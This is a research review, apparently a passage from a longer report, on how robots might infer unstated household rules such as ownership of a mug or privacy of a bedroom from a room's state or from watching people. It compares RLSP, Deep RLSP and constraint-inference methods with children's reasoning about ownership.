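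So the robot's behaviour depends heavily on numbers it can't infer from the room. The robot in the table started by assuming an average cost of 2, and with λ at 1 it would have gone around the vase before seeing any evidence. Shah and colleagues were able to tune λ for each method they compared because they knew what the simulated person wanted, but nobody could tune it that way in Ana's flat.

The two rewards also conflict in a deeper way. Ana asks the robot to clear the living room because she wants it to be different, but everything RLSP infers from the room favours leaving it as it is. Shah and Krasheninnikov give the example of a messy room, where the inferred reward gives the robot no reason to clean up, even though the instruction may.

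Shah and colleagues also tried starting the inference from the instruction, by centring the prior on the task reward instead of on zero. This seems more principled, but it assumes that what Ana was doing before the robot came is probably similar to what she now wants the robot to do. They found that the two methods performed very similarly, though there was some evidence that plain addition was slightly more robust.

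A better solution might be to split the inferred reward into the task Ana was pursuing ("go to the black door") and the conditions she respected along the way ("don't break vases"). The robot would then keep her conditions and replace her task with its own. Comparing many people with different tasks could reveal the split, since the conditions are largely the same for everybody. Shah and colleagues proposed this but didn't build it. They also suggested that the robot could tell the person about any conflict and ask how to proceed.

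### Results in four small worlds

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in gridworlds, which are simulated rooms made of squares. A simulated person called Alice acts first, and then the robot arrives with an instruction that leaves something out. The researchers compared RLSP with a robot that follows only the instruction, and with two side-effect penalties, one for any change in the room's features and one for making states of the world harder to reach.

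| World | Instruction only | Penalty for any change | Penalty for lost options | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with a vase | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Toy train | Failed | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Apples | Failed | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| Batteries, complete instruction | Succeeded | Only if the penalty was small | Only if the penalty was small | Succeeded |
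| Batteries, incomplete instruction | Failed | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |

In the room with the purple door, RLSP inferred a negative weight on broken vases, as in the calculation for Ana. It also inferred a small positive weight on carpets because Alice's likely routes to her own door happened to cross them, a mistake that was harmless here.

The toy train runs around a track and breaks if anyone steps on it. This example tests whether a method can distinguish what people do from what happens by itself. The robot that penalised any change broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays in the same place. RLSP inferred that Alice didn't want the train broken, but it gave no weight to the train's position, because her preferences weren't needed to explain where the train was.

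In the apple world, the robot gets no instruction. It finds two apples in a basket near some trees, and the basket was empty when Alice began. Apples don't get into baskets by themselves, so RLSP infers that she wanted them there, and the robot goes on picking. Neither penalty can produce this behaviour, because a penalty can only discourage actions.

Shah and colleagues doubt that this ability is desirable, since the robot might perform a task it has inferred instead of the one it was given. If Ana has left a jigsaw half finished on the table, the robot could infer by the same reasoning that she would like it completed. Most people who do jigsaws would be annoyed if the robot finished one for them.

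The battery world tests whether a robot can tell when a side effect is acceptable. The train now stops unless it gets a new battery every 10 steps. Alice began with two batteries, and when the robot arrives, one is left and the train is still running. In the harder version, the instruction mentions only the purple door. RLSP inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, and the robot used the last battery to keep it going. Both penalties counted using up a battery as damage.

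RLSP also inferred that Alice disliked batteries. It had no good way to avoid this, because a person who wants the train to run and a person who wants to get rid of batteries would leave the room in nearly the same state. The error made no difference in the battery world. In a kitchen, the same error might lead a robot to decide that Ana wants to get rid of her coffee beans because they keep disappearing.

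These results show that the state of a room can reveal preferences about both what to avoid and what to do. They provide little evidence about how often this inference would work in a real home, because Shah and colleagues designed the worlds to display the algorithm's properties, wrote the features by hand and gave the robot perfect knowledge of what every action does. In a fifth world they included, where the vase stood far from Alice's path, RLSP failed and both penalties succeeded.

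### When the robot doesn't know how the past began

In those tests, the robot was given Alice's exact starting state. A robot in a real flat would not have this information, so Shah and colleagues repeated the tests with a robot that treated every starting state as equally likely.

RLSP still solved all four worlds, although most of the weights became smaller. In many of the pasts it now considered, Alice started somewhere that would never have led her near the vase, so those pasts gave no evidence about whether she minded breaking it. In the apple world, she might have started with an apple or two already in the basket, so she would have picked fewer and presumably cared less about picking them.

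Leaving the starting state unspecified also removed some errors. The positive weight RLSP had mistakenly given to carpets shrank to almost nothing, because it was no longer fitting its weights to the few routes from one known square to one door. Shah and colleagues conclude that designers needn't choose the robot's assumptions about the starting state especially carefully, though they add that this may be true only in their gridworlds.

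The horizon *T* matters more. If the robot assumes that Alice took only one or two actions before it arrived, it learns very little, because almost any goal is compatible with so few.

If a robot assumes that a person was there for longer than she really was, its inferences about what not to do get stronger, but its inferences about what to do get worse. A vase that has supposedly lasted 100 steps seems better protected than one that has lasted 10, just as five trips gave Ana's robot more evidence than one would have. But if the robot thinks someone picked only two apples in 100 steps, it will conclude that she didn't want apples much. In the battery world, the only past that fits is one in which Alice waited until the 98th step to put the battery in, and hardly any preference would explain that.

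Shah and colleagues describe this as graceful, since the robot at worst falls back on following its instruction. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, call RLSP highly sensitive to the horizon. Both descriptions fit the results, but "graceful" seems closer for unstated prohibitions. A robot that doesn't know how long Ana has lived in her flat can overestimate the time and still learn not to break her things. It will sometimes be cautious without good reason. If she moved in yesterday, for example, the vase may be intact only because she has hardly walked past it yet.

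### Simulating backwards with learned models

As it stands, RLSP can't be used outside a gridworld, because nobody can list every state of a real flat or write down what every action does to it. Deep RLSP, an extension presented in 2021, uses neural networks to replace most of what the designers had to supply. Lindner and Shah explain that it samples likely pasts instead of summing over every possible one.

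To do this, the algorithm needs two models that run backwards in time. The inverse policy takes a state and predicts the action a person just took to reach it. The inverse dynamics model takes that state and action and predicts the previous state. If the robot finds a mug on a drying rack, the inverse policy might predict that somebody just put it down, and the inverse dynamics model would then predict a person standing there holding the mug. By alternating between the two models, the algorithm can go back any number of steps.

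Deep RLSP then improves its weights in three steps:

1. It simulates backwards from the observed state, to estimate what must have happened.
2. It simulates forwards, to see what an agent with the current reward would do.
3. It raises the weights on features that are more common in the backward simulations, and lowers the weights on features that are more common in the forward ones.

When the two sets of simulations match, the weights stop changing. RLSP makes the same comparison between the real Ana and the simulated one, but here both sides are estimated from samples.

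The features are learned too, by a network called a variational autoencoder. It compresses each state into a short list of numbers and is trained to rebuild the state from them, so the list keeps whatever matters most for rebuilding. The training data for the features and the inverse dynamics came from an agent that acted at random, so no person had to supply any. The inverse policy is trained on the behaviour of the current forward policy. Lindner and Shah didn't have to learn the forward dynamics, because they had a simulator.

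They tested Deep RLSP in MuJoCo, a physics simulator researchers often use to teach simulated bodies to walk. For each test, they trained an agent on a known reward, then gave Deep RLSP only a single state from that agent's behaviour. Two simulated bodies, the Cheetah and the Hopper, learned to move forward, though not as well as agents trained on the known reward. An earlier method that learns from human judgements needed a person to compare 750 pairs of video clips before the Cheetah could run.

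A harder test used skills with no known reward function, such as balancing the Cheetah on its front leg. Lindner and Shah therefore judged the balancing by watching videos. Deep RLSP learned the broad outline of the skill from one state, but the Cheetah's head sometimes touches the ground in the videos.

A single state in the MuJoCo physics simulator reveals more than one look at a living room because it includes the speed of every joint as well as its position. One state is therefore enough to show that a simulated Cheetah robot is running. Nearly everything in Ana's living room is still, so speed can't distinguish a vase that somebody has walked around for ten years from one delivered this morning.

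The tests also had little to do with prohibitions. Each one measured whether the algorithm could reproduce a movement, and none contained anything like a vase that a careless agent would break. Lindner and Shah think the method is very promising for learning safety constraints. That is reasonable given what RLSP did in the gridworlds, but their experiments don't test whether the method can learn such constraints.

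Deep RLSP would need other changes before it could work in a home. Lindner and Shah expect that their simple ways of learning the features and the inverse models won't work in much bigger environments or on real robots. An agent may learn how a Cheetah's legs move by acting at random for long enough, but nobody would let a robot learn that way in a kitchen, where it could break things. In their experiments, the "human" and the "robot" also had the same body, so the robot could copy the inferred behaviour directly. Ana's robot would have to work out what her behaviour implies for a machine that moves differently and has a different job.

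### What came after

Few researchers seem to have worked on learning preferences from a single state since then. The clearest direct successor is the work of Chandra and colleagues, who wanted to explain how people do it. They point out that a person can tell from one panel of a comic what the characters have been doing and what they are about to do.

RLSP assumes that the robot arrives just as Alice finishes, which is odd in a home, where people are often in the middle of something. Someone may still be about to put away the bag of shopping on the kitchen counter, for example. Chandra and colleagues instead assume that the snapshot could come from any point along a person's path, and they consider paths of every length.

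They then apply the size principle to these paths. Any given step of a short path is more likely to be the one in the snapshot than any given step of a long path. Other things being equal, a short path through the observed state therefore explains the snapshot better.

Chandra and colleagues borrowed a technique from computer graphics to find likely paths quickly. Programs that draw realistic scenes trace rays of light backwards from the camera, because most of the light that leaves a lamp never reaches the camera. Their algorithm similarly starts from the observed state and works backwards, choosing earlier states from which the person would probably have moved to the current one. At every step it makes a weighted random choice about whether to go back further, then corrects the result for the effect of that choice.

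In a room of 7 by 7 squares, the new algorithm used 10 simulated paths for each possible goal and gave results comparable to those of an earlier method that needed over 300,000. Its conclusions also correlated strongly with the judgements of 200 people who looked at the same snapshots.

One of the tasks resembles what a newcomer to a home has to do. Somebody was spelling a word with six letter blocks when a fire alarm went off, and the algorithm had to infer from the blocks left on the table which word it was and which blocks the person had touched. A robot that could tell which things in a room somebody had handled would have a useful cue to who owns them. But the algorithm chooses from a list of goals that the researchers supply, all of them things the person is trying to achieve, so it cannot represent something the person is trying to avoid.

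Other recent work has improved some of the parts that were hard to learn in Deep RLSP, though for different purposes. *Orca* (2026) describes a model that predicts how a scene changes forwards and backwards in time, and describing a past event in words can guide the backward prediction. According to the survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), models that infer which action connects one state to the next now let researchers label the actions in large collections of video, so that robots can learn from the videos. Better models of this kind might let a robot simulate the past of a real room, but neither paper uses them to infer what people want.

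RLSP also assumes that Ana has known what she wants all along. Methods that watch people have begun to relax this assumption. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer the preferences of someone who is still discovering them. Someone who has just moved into a flat may put the mugs in three different cupboards before she finds the one she likes, so a robot that arrived in the second week could mistake that week's cupboard for her settled preference. But the method needs a record of her actions, so the robot would have to be there from the start.

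## Which household prohibitions leave no trace in the state?

RLSP can infer a rule from the state of a home only if people who ignored the rule would probably have left the home looking different. Somebody who didn't care about Ana's vase would have broken it sooner or later, and it would have stayed broken. But people can ignore many household rules without changing how the home looks. Ana's mug looks the same whether or not guests may drink from it, and a visitor who looks around Ben's bedroom leaves it as it was.

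### A vase that nobody walks past

Shah and colleagues built one room to show where RLSP fails. Alice starts in the bottom left corner. The vase is nowhere near the shortest route to her goal, but it is on the robot's route to the purple door. RLSP gave broken vases a weight close to zero, and the robot broke the vase.

The inference itself was sound. Alice would have left that vase intact whether she treasured it or had forgotten it existed, so finding it intact is no evidence of whether she cares about it.

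In this test, the robot knew where Alice had started. When it knew only that she could have started anywhere, it went around the vase. One possible starting point was the purple door, and the shortest route from there to Alice's goal runs through the vase. If Alice didn't mind breaking it, she would probably have done so on that route, so the intact vase was evidence that she did mind. Shah and colleagues find it counterintuitive that the robot did better when it knew less about where Alice had started.

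The repair provides weak evidence. In the earlier calculation for Ana, one trip that left the vase intact favoured the view that she cared about it by 3.5 to 1. If only one in four starting points would have taken her past the vase, the odds fall to 1.2 to 1.

The repair also requires a plausible past in which Ana could have broken the vase. If she keeps it on top of a wardrobe, no starting point provides one. A robot with a long dusting arm may be the first thing in the flat that could knock it off.

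A child can assume that a vase belongs to somebody without knowing where Ana walked. Nicholson, in *Young Children Think Differently about Ownership*, describes an experiment in which children saw pictures of objects and said whether each belonged to anyone. They said yes for 89% of the human-made objects, but for only 28% of natural ones such as leaves and shells. Children under six tended not to say yes for unfamiliar manufactured objects unless the experimenter called them human-made. So being human-made works best as a cue to ownership when a child recognises the object, as she should with most vases.

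### A rule that doesn't bind the owner

Ana's mug is a harder case, and uncertainty about where she started doesn't help. This conclusion comes from reasoning, not experiment, because Shah and colleagues tested only worlds with one resident and no rules about property.

Suppose Ana lives alone and has never had a guest. The robot is considering two possible rules: that anyone may use the mug, or that only Ana may. She is free to use it under both, so she is equally likely to fill it, wash it or leave it on her desk. Every possible past therefore has the same probability under both rules. RLSP adds up the probabilities of the pasts that end in the observed room, so the totals are the same too:

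p(s₀ | only Ana may use the mug) = p(s₀ | anyone may use the mug)

Dividing one side by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which the robot should multiply its odds by. Here the ratio is 1, so the odds don't change. Ten trips past the vase would take even odds to about 300,000 to 1, but ten thousand mornings of coffee would leave the odds for the mug the same. Even a film of Ana's whole life in the flat would not help, because the two rules make the same predictions about everything she does.

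Adding a feature for the rule, such as "somebody other than Ana is using the mug", doesn't solve this. Ana, real or simulated, is the only person acting in the pasts that RLSP compares, so the feature never occurs and its weight stays at zero.

Without such a feature, the robot may learn a reward that is worse than none. RLSP scores states of the world, regardless of who brought them about. If the mug was in the cupboard when Ana's day began, and the robot finds it on her desk full of coffee, it can reason, as it did about the apples in the basket, that someone had to fill the mug, so Ana must have wanted it full. The robot then scores well by filling the mug, no matter who drinks from it.

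In the battery world, the robot similarly used the last battery to keep Alice's train running. This was a success only because the battery didn't belong to a flatmate.

Children avoid this confusion if they understand that the same object can be good for one person to use and off limits to another. The theory that Smith-Flores and colleagues tested starts from a simple formula for how people choose what to do:

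U(p, o) = R(o) − C(p)

The value U of a plan *p* with outcome *o* is the reward of the outcome minus the cost of the plan. Rewards and costs belong to particular people. Ana benefits from her mug, and she bears the loss if Ben breaks it. A robot could keep a separate score for each person, but the traces Ana leaves would help it estimate only her score.

*Because it's hers* reports an experiment in which younger preschoolers, after hearing who owned an object, often cited ownership to explain why somebody should not use it, but not why somebody could. This fits the earlier evidence that young children think of ownership mainly as a right to exclude others.

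Neither the child nor the robot can infer this rule from Ana's mug. The child learned it, or was born ready to learn it, before she arrived, so in the flat she only has to work out whose mug it is.

### Going into Ben's bedroom

A rule against entering a room is different because going in usually changes nothing that lasts. The flat would look the same today whether Ana spent a minute in Ben's room yesterday or waited for him in the hall. The likelihood ratio will be close to 1, though not exactly 1, because a detour into the bedroom takes time that Ana could have spent on something else.

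Jacobs, Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger (2021) found in *What happened here?* that children can work out what somebody did from indirect evidence, and that when evidence is missing, they consider how hard it would have been to conceal. A child who reasons this way should conclude very little from a tidy bedroom or a clean mug. RLSP can also give less weight to missing evidence that would have been easy to remove, provided the robot's model includes the fact that a used mug can be washed clean but a broken vase can't be mended.

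Ben has slept in the bed and left a book open on it. A robot that models only one resident could wrongly infer from these traces that being in the bedroom is good. A child who knew the room was Ben's would treat the same traces as a reason to stay out.

### Evidence from the other resident

The argument about the mug depended on Ana living alone, but Ben lives there too, and the rule does bind him. Suppose the robot finds every other mug dirty in the sink, Ana's mug clean on her desk, and a glass with coffee dregs beside Ben's armchair. Hot coffee is unpleasant to drink from a glass. If, with the other mugs dirty, Ben would use a glass 8 times in 10 when Ana's mug was off limits but only 1 time in 10 when he was free to use it, the glass is evidence for the prohibition, with a likelihood ratio of 8 to 1.

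To use this evidence, the robot has to model Ana and Ben separately. If it treats them as one person, it will see that person sometimes drink from the mug and sometimes go to some trouble to avoid it, and it may conclude that the person hardly cares either way.

It also has to assume that the glass was Ben's, that the mug was already clean when he made the coffee, and that he doesn't just like drinking from a glass. Most days provide no such evidence, because when Ben's own mug is clean, he will probably use it whether or not Ana's is off limits.

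Even strong evidence that Ana has forbidden Ben to use her mug doesn't show that she has forbidden anyone else. She may have banned only him, perhaps because he chipped her last one. To infer that it is forbidden too, the robot must also assume that the rule treats all non-owners alike and that a robot counts as a non-owner.

Children can also be misled when someone holds back. In *Young children infer preferences from a single action* (2016), three- and four-year-olds who saw somebody take the worse of two toys were more likely to think she preferred that toy than if she had taken neither. Five- and six-year-olds considered that something physical might have limited her choice, or that the better toy might belong to somebody else. Adults considered physical limits but, surprisingly, not ownership.

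So a six-year-old who knows that the good mug is Ana's may realise that Ben's plain mug isn't necessarily his favourite. The robot would instead have to infer a rule it doesn't yet know from Ben's choice. That is harder, and the experiment didn't test whether children can do it. A rule that Ben always keeps may also be easy to miss. *The Role of Alternatives in Children's Reasoning about Constrained Choices* suggests that constraints may become less noticeable when they stay constant, as they often do in social life.

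### Locks, labels and chairs in doorways

Another reply is that Ana might not behave the same way under both rules. If she doesn't want guests to use her mug, she might write her name on it or put out other mugs for them. The state of the flat would then be more probable under one rule than the other, so the likelihood ratio would no longer be 1.

People do read objects as messages of this kind. Lopez-Brau (2023), in *The Social Representation of the Physical World*, showed 160 American adults pictures of two exits, one with an object in or beside it, such as a plant, a chair or a pile of books. People could easily have got past the object. When it was in the doorway, 87.5% thought somebody was telling them not to use that exit. When it was beside the doorway, 60% did, which was not reliably different from chance.

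Lopez-Brau also asked 133 Tsimane' adults, who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon, whether a friend wanted them to come in or stay away. When an object was in the doorway, 85.7% said the friend wanted them to stay away, compared with 30.1% when it was to one side.

The Americans already knew somebody wanted them either to use the exit or to avoid it, so they only had to work out which. A robot would first have to notice that there was a message. Adults can do this to some extent. In another experiment, 72.5% of 80 people picked the partly blocked door when asked which one somebody was using to tell them something.

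RLSP would instead infer that Ben likes having a chair in his doorway, because the chair couldn't have moved there by itself. The robot might then squeeze past it into the bedroom, taking care not to move it.

To understand the chair as a message, the robot needs to model how Ben expects other people to interpret it. Lopez-Brau built a model of this kind of reasoning and tested it with a story about a farmer who puts boulders in front of pomegranate trees to keep hikers away. Eighty adults judged what the farmer expected of the hikers. When the hikers believed the boulders were natural, participants took a single boulder to mean that the farmer didn't expect the hikers to want the fruit much. When the hikers knew the farmer had put it there, participants thought he might expect them to want the fruit but respect his wishes. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with participants'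 judgments.

Some signals require less reasoning because people already know what they mean. A traffic cone in the doorway kept 100% of people away, and one beside the door still kept 93% away. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) suggest that people may work out a signal's meaning once and then remember it. They review evidence that small, easily moved objects can mark a seat as taken or show that something has an owner.

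The table lists some traces the robot might find in the flat and what it would have to assume to infer a prohibition from each.

| Trace | What the robot must assume |
|---|---|
| A locked drawer in the hall | Somebody locked it to keep people out, and not because it slides open |
| "ANA" written on a milk carton | A name on food identifies its owner, unlike "DECAF" on the coffee tin |
| Ben's bedroom door is closed | He closed it for privacy, and not to keep the room warm |
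| The mug is on Ana's desk | The desk is hers, and so are the things on it |
| A row of plain mugs by the kettle | Ana put them there so that guests would leave hers alone |

None of these assumptions can come from a single look at the flat. Children already hold some of them, such as that things on a person's territory usually belong to that person. Lopez-Brau tested only adults, so it is less clear how a four-year-old would interpret a chair in a doorway.

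A robot that treats a closed door as a warning must also be careful about what it infers from an open one. Suppose Ben would close his door on 9 days out of 10 if he minded visitors, and on 6 out of 10 if he didn't. A closed door favours a prohibition by only 1.5 to 1, while an open one counts against it by 4 to 1. If the robot began with odds of 50 to 1 that a bedroom is private, an open door would reduce them to 12.5 to 1, which is high enough to keep it out. If it began with even odds, the open door would make them 4 to 1 against a prohibition, and the robot would probably go in.

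People also put up signals mainly for those who might not know a rule. If Ana and Ben never have visitors, neither has much reason to label anything, however strongly they feel about it. People are unlikely to mark rules that seem obvious, either. Hardly anybody writes "private" on the letters on the hall table, so a robot that relied on signals would miss many rules that people are surprised to see broken.

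### Rooms that don't match anyone's wishes

RLSP assumes that the state of a home reflects what the people in it want, but they may not have had time to make it the way they want. Lindner and Shah give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. The robot could hardly infer from the mess how clean Bob wants his room.

The inference depends on how much free time the robot assumes Bob had. If tidying takes an hour and he had 20 free hours last week, the mess is evidence that he doesn't mind it, but not if he had no free time. RLSP can't estimate his free time independently, since the designers choose the number of steps it assumes he had.

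The mistake could also lead the robot to break a prohibition. Papers all over the floor may look as if nobody cares about them, even though Bob is halfway through his tax return and knows where each one is. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people often make long, multi-stage plans, and that a robot might infer the wrong rewards if it assumes too short a past. They don't know how serious this would be outside their gridworlds.

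Jara-Ettinger and Schachner note that people will also jump to the conclusion that the occupant of a messy room is disorganised. But a child can leave Bob's papers alone without deciding whether he likes the mess, because they belong to him either way.

A shared home may not match either resident's wishes. If Ana likes the heating at 22 degrees and Ben likes it at 18, they may settle on 20, and a robot that models them as one person will infer a preference that neither has. Lindner and Shah say that treating everyone as a single agent ignores the constraints people impose on one another, and that homes with several people will probably need new algorithms. Those constraints include the unstated prohibitions that the robot is trying to learn. Ben may keep his guitar under the bed because Ana won't have it in the living room, but the robot would infer that he likes it there.

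Young children find this hard too. In *Reading the room*, children saw toys in high or low places, in homes with or without somebody else who might want them, and inferred what the owners liked. A toy on a high shelf presumably means something different if the owner has a little brother. Four- and five-year-olds failed to combine the two facts when they saw where a toy already was, but succeeded when they had to predict where its owner would put it. Six- and seven-year-olds managed both tasks. The four-year-old visiting Ana might therefore make the robot's mistake about the guitar.

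The robot may at least be able to tell how many people a home is for. In *From chopped to cooked*, Yang, Wong and colleagues asked adults whether simulated kitchens suited one cook or two. The time a second cook would save predicted their answers only moderately well (a correlation of 0.59), but adding the number of cutting boards raised the correlation to 0.97. Two toothbrushes in Ana's bathroom would similarly show the robot that it needs two models, but not what either should contain.

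Some good conditions in a home exist without anyone having created them. Shah and colleagues use the example of oxygen, which people want in the atmosphere but did not put there, so RLSP would not infer that people value it. The researchers consider this of limited relevance to household robots, which seems right, but smaller examples are possible. Ana may rely on a good phone signal in her flat that she has no way to affect. If the robot's motor interferes with the signal, the robot will have had no evidence from the flat's past that she would mind.

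A child probably wouldn't think of the phone signal either. But for objects, she can use territory as a cue to ownership even when no one has put in any effort, as with the plants that the wind had sown on a man's lawn.

### Missing features and mistaken physics

RLSP can only give weights to features it already has, and it can't learn new ones from the room it observes. Lindner and Shah explain that a network that tried to learn a whole reward function from one state would probably give that exact state a score of 1 and every other state 0. The robot would then have no reason to treat a broken vase as worse than a moved cushion.

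Deep RLSP therefore learns its features separately, but this would not have been enough even in the gridworlds. The two doors in them are locations that nothing marks as important, so Lindner and Shah went back to the handwritten features for those tests. The learned features probably omit ownership for the same reason. If Ana and Ben have identical mugs, the network that learns the features can rebuild both perfectly without recording whose is whose. Children also have trouble with identical objects, but they do look for an owner.

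The robot also needs to be right about what actions do. Suppose it wrongly believes that walking into the vase breaks it only half the time. With everything else as before, five trips that leave the vase intact would favour the hypothesis that somebody cares about it by less than 5 to 1, when the correct figure is over 500 to 1. A robot that didn't know dust settles by itself could wrongly infer that somebody wants the vase dusty.

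Shah and colleagues note that a robot can't learn how the world works from a single state. They suggest that it could learn while acting and revise its estimate of people's preferences as its model of the world improves. By age four, most children have dropped enough things to know roughly what breaks, though they may still misjudge a glass vase that looks like plastic.

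## Do watching people, limiting side effects or studying room arrangement recover more?

A robot that stayed in the flat for a few weeks could watch what Ana and Ben do, instead of inferring it from the state of the room as RLSP does. This would help with Ana's mug in particular, because on some mornings it will be the nearest clean mug and Ben will walk past it to fetch another. Other researchers have designed robots to change as little as possible, or have studied how people arrange their belongings. Those methods protect some things that RLSP would let a robot break, but they don't recover the rule about the mug.

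### Avoiding something that would have paid

Constraint inference identifies prohibitions from actions that would have helped a person but that the person avoided. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) gives the robot a model of the surroundings and a reward function for the person's task, such as reaching a goal by a short route. The robot then looks for the prohibitions that best explain why the person passes up actions that would earn more reward. A prohibition can cover a place, a kind of action or anything with a particular feature.

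As in RLSP, people choose better options more often. The probability of a path ξ with total reward R(ξ) is

P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z

where Z adds up exp(R) over every path that the rules allow. A new prohibition removes paths from Z, which makes all the remaining paths more probable. The best prohibition removes as much probability as possible without removing anything the person actually did.

Suppose Ben needs something to drink his coffee from. Ana's mug is clean and within reach, so using it takes 1 unit of effort. A plain mug from the kitchen takes 3, and a crystal glass that Ana inherited takes 5 because it is on top of a high cabinet. Ben isn't allowed to use Ana's mug or the glass, but nobody has told the robot this. The table gives the probability of each choice under three hypotheses.

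| Ben's choice | Nothing forbidden | Ana's mug forbidden | Crystal glass forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's mug | 0.867 | 0 | 0.881 |
| Plain mug | 0.117 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| Crystal glass | 0.016 | 0.119 | 0 |

If Ben takes the plain mug one morning, that choice is 7.5 times as probable if Ana's mug is forbidden as it is if nothing is. After three such mornings, the ratio is about 420. For a rule against using the crystal glass, three mornings give a ratio of only 1.05, because hardly anyone would climb a cabinet for a glass even if it were allowed. The robot therefore learns that Ana's mug, which Ben was tempted to use, is forbidden, but doesn't learn that the crystal glass is too.

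Scobee and Sastry's algorithm had the same limitation in a simulated room of 9 by 9 squares. From 100 demonstrations, it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because someone heading for the bottom right corner would almost never make that move even if it were allowed.

An algorithm that could choose any set of prohibitions would forbid everything it hadn't seen anyone do, which amounts to residual prohibition. To avoid this, Scobee and Sastry add one prohibition at a time and stop when the next would improve the fit by less than a set threshold. A low threshold produces more false prohibitions, especially with fewer than ten demonstrations. The designers therefore have to decide how readily the robot should treat things nobody has done as forbidden, because watching Ben doesn't determine this.

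The researchers also recorded 16 volunteers walking across a floor with an obstacle on it. The researchers had already learned a normal reward from people crossing the empty floor. The algorithm detected an obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the obstacle's squares and wrongly marked three others as forbidden. It doesn't distinguish squares that people can't cross from squares that they mustn't cross, so it would treat a locked bedroom and a private one alike.

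The algorithm can learn a prohibition only if every demonstration respects it. If the robot pools Ana's mornings with Ben's, the first time Ana drinks from her mug rules out any ban on using it, so the robot again has to model them separately. A single morning when Ben borrows the mug with Ana's permission also rules out the ban.

### Is it a rule, or does Ben dislike the mug?

Ben might avoid Ana's mug because he finds it ugly. If there were no rule but his dislike were equivalent to 4 units of effort, he would take the plain mug with probability 0.79, compared with 0.88 under the rule. Three mornings of taking the plain mug favour the rule by only 1.4 to 1. A stronger dislike would fit even better, so no number of ordinary mornings can exclude dislike as the explanation.

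An unusual morning is more informative than a routine one. If all the plain mugs were at the bottom of a full sink, a man who merely disliked Ana's mug might use it anyway, while a man following a rule against using it would wash a plain one.

Researchers have long known about this ambiguity. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Researchers usually get around this by assuming that the rewards can be observed and using an algorithm to find the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour. That assumption is reasonable for a simulated robot whose designers wrote its reward, but nobody can give a household robot a list of Ben's preferences in crockery.

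A rule can also hide how much someone wants something. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example with two actions, one of which is allowed at most three-quarters of the time. Once a person reaches that limit, making the action more rewarding doesn't change what they do. If Ben is allowed the television three evenings in four and always takes all three, a robot can't tell whether he likes television or loves it.

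Ben may also avoid something because he can't do it. In *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025), skilled people demonstrate a task through a restrictive control interface that makes their movements slow and broken into segments, and the robot has to find the faster way they couldn't show it. A robot using constraint inference would treat the same missing shortcut as evidence that it was forbidden. If Ben never uses the top shelf, the robot needs to know whether he is tall enough to reach it before concluding that it is off limits.

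### From grid squares to neural networks

Scobee and Sastry's method works through a list of possible states, which nobody could write for a real kitchen. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list with a neural network that scores each combination of situation and action between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). They illustrate the idea with two bridges. The lower bridge is the quicker route to the goal but has a lion on it, so the expert takes the upper one. A learner who watches the expert can infer that something is wrong with the lower bridge without knowing about the lion.

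Training alternates between two steps. First, the algorithm trains an agent to earn as much reward as it can under the current prohibitions. Then it compares that agent with the expert and lowers the scores of whatever the agent does but the expert doesn't. An extra term pulls all the scores towards 1 so that the network forbids as little as possible, which is a mild form of natural liberty.

In one test, an agent was supposed to travel around a track and earned 3 points whenever it moved onto a golden tile. It stepped back and forth on one tile when it had no constraints, but went around the track when it had constraints learned from the expert. In other tests, simulated bodies called HalfCheetah and Ant learned not to go backwards past a certain line.

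In the experiment most relevant to a household robot, Anwar and colleagues took a constraint learned from one robot, Ant, and applied it to a much simpler robot and to an Ant with two disabled legs. Both did as well as an expert. Two comparison methods also kept the robots out of the forbidden area, but they prohibited so much else that the robots received less reward than ones that ignored the constraint.

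A robot that learns from people needs this kind of transfer because its body is different from theirs. But the transfer relies on the constraint being the same for everyone, like the speed limit that Anwar and colleagues give as an example. If Ana owns a mug, a constraint learned from her would let the robot use it, and one learned from Ben would stop Ana from using it if the robot applied it to everybody.

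Later work deals mostly with other weaknesses:

- *Too little variety.* *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes how to infer one constraint from several tasks. If Ben keeps away from Ana's desk when he makes coffee, when he looks for a pen and when he vacuums, his taste in mugs can't explain all three.
- *Uninformative demonstrations.* *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) has the algorithm choose where a demonstration should start and end, so that the route between them reveals more about the constraint. In the flat, the robot would have to get Ben to make coffee on a morning when the other mugs were dirty.
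- *Too much caution.* Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, value each action by combining its expected reward with an estimate of how safe the resulting states are, so that a robot can depart from the demonstrations when the gain is large.

*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) describes a method that learned collision-avoidance constraints for a quadcopter and a swimming robot. Collisions are bad regardless of who causes them or who owns the obstacle, so this success is little evidence that a robot could learn whose mug it may use.

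### What a whole crowd objects to

People who want different things may still object to the same dangers. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) uses this overlap to separate safety rules from personal goals. The learner is given pairs of short behaviour clips and told which clip each user preferred, but not what the users were trying to achieve or which clips were unsafe.

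In one model, each user's reward is a personal part minus a shared penalty K for anything unsafe. If K is large enough, every user prefers every safe clip to every unsafe one. If a clip has 10 steps and personal taste adds or subtracts at most 1 unit per step, taste can separate two clips by at most 20 units. Any K above 20 is therefore large enough, and a reward learned from enough comparisons will rank the safe clips higher.

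That learned reward also reflects the tastes of whoever makes most of the judgments. If Ben is home all day and judges ten times as many clips as Ana, the robot will learn to avoid danger but also to do things Ben's way. Lin and Brown found that when such a reward was added to the reward for a new task, the results were very sensitive to the weight on each. RLSP has the same problem with λ.

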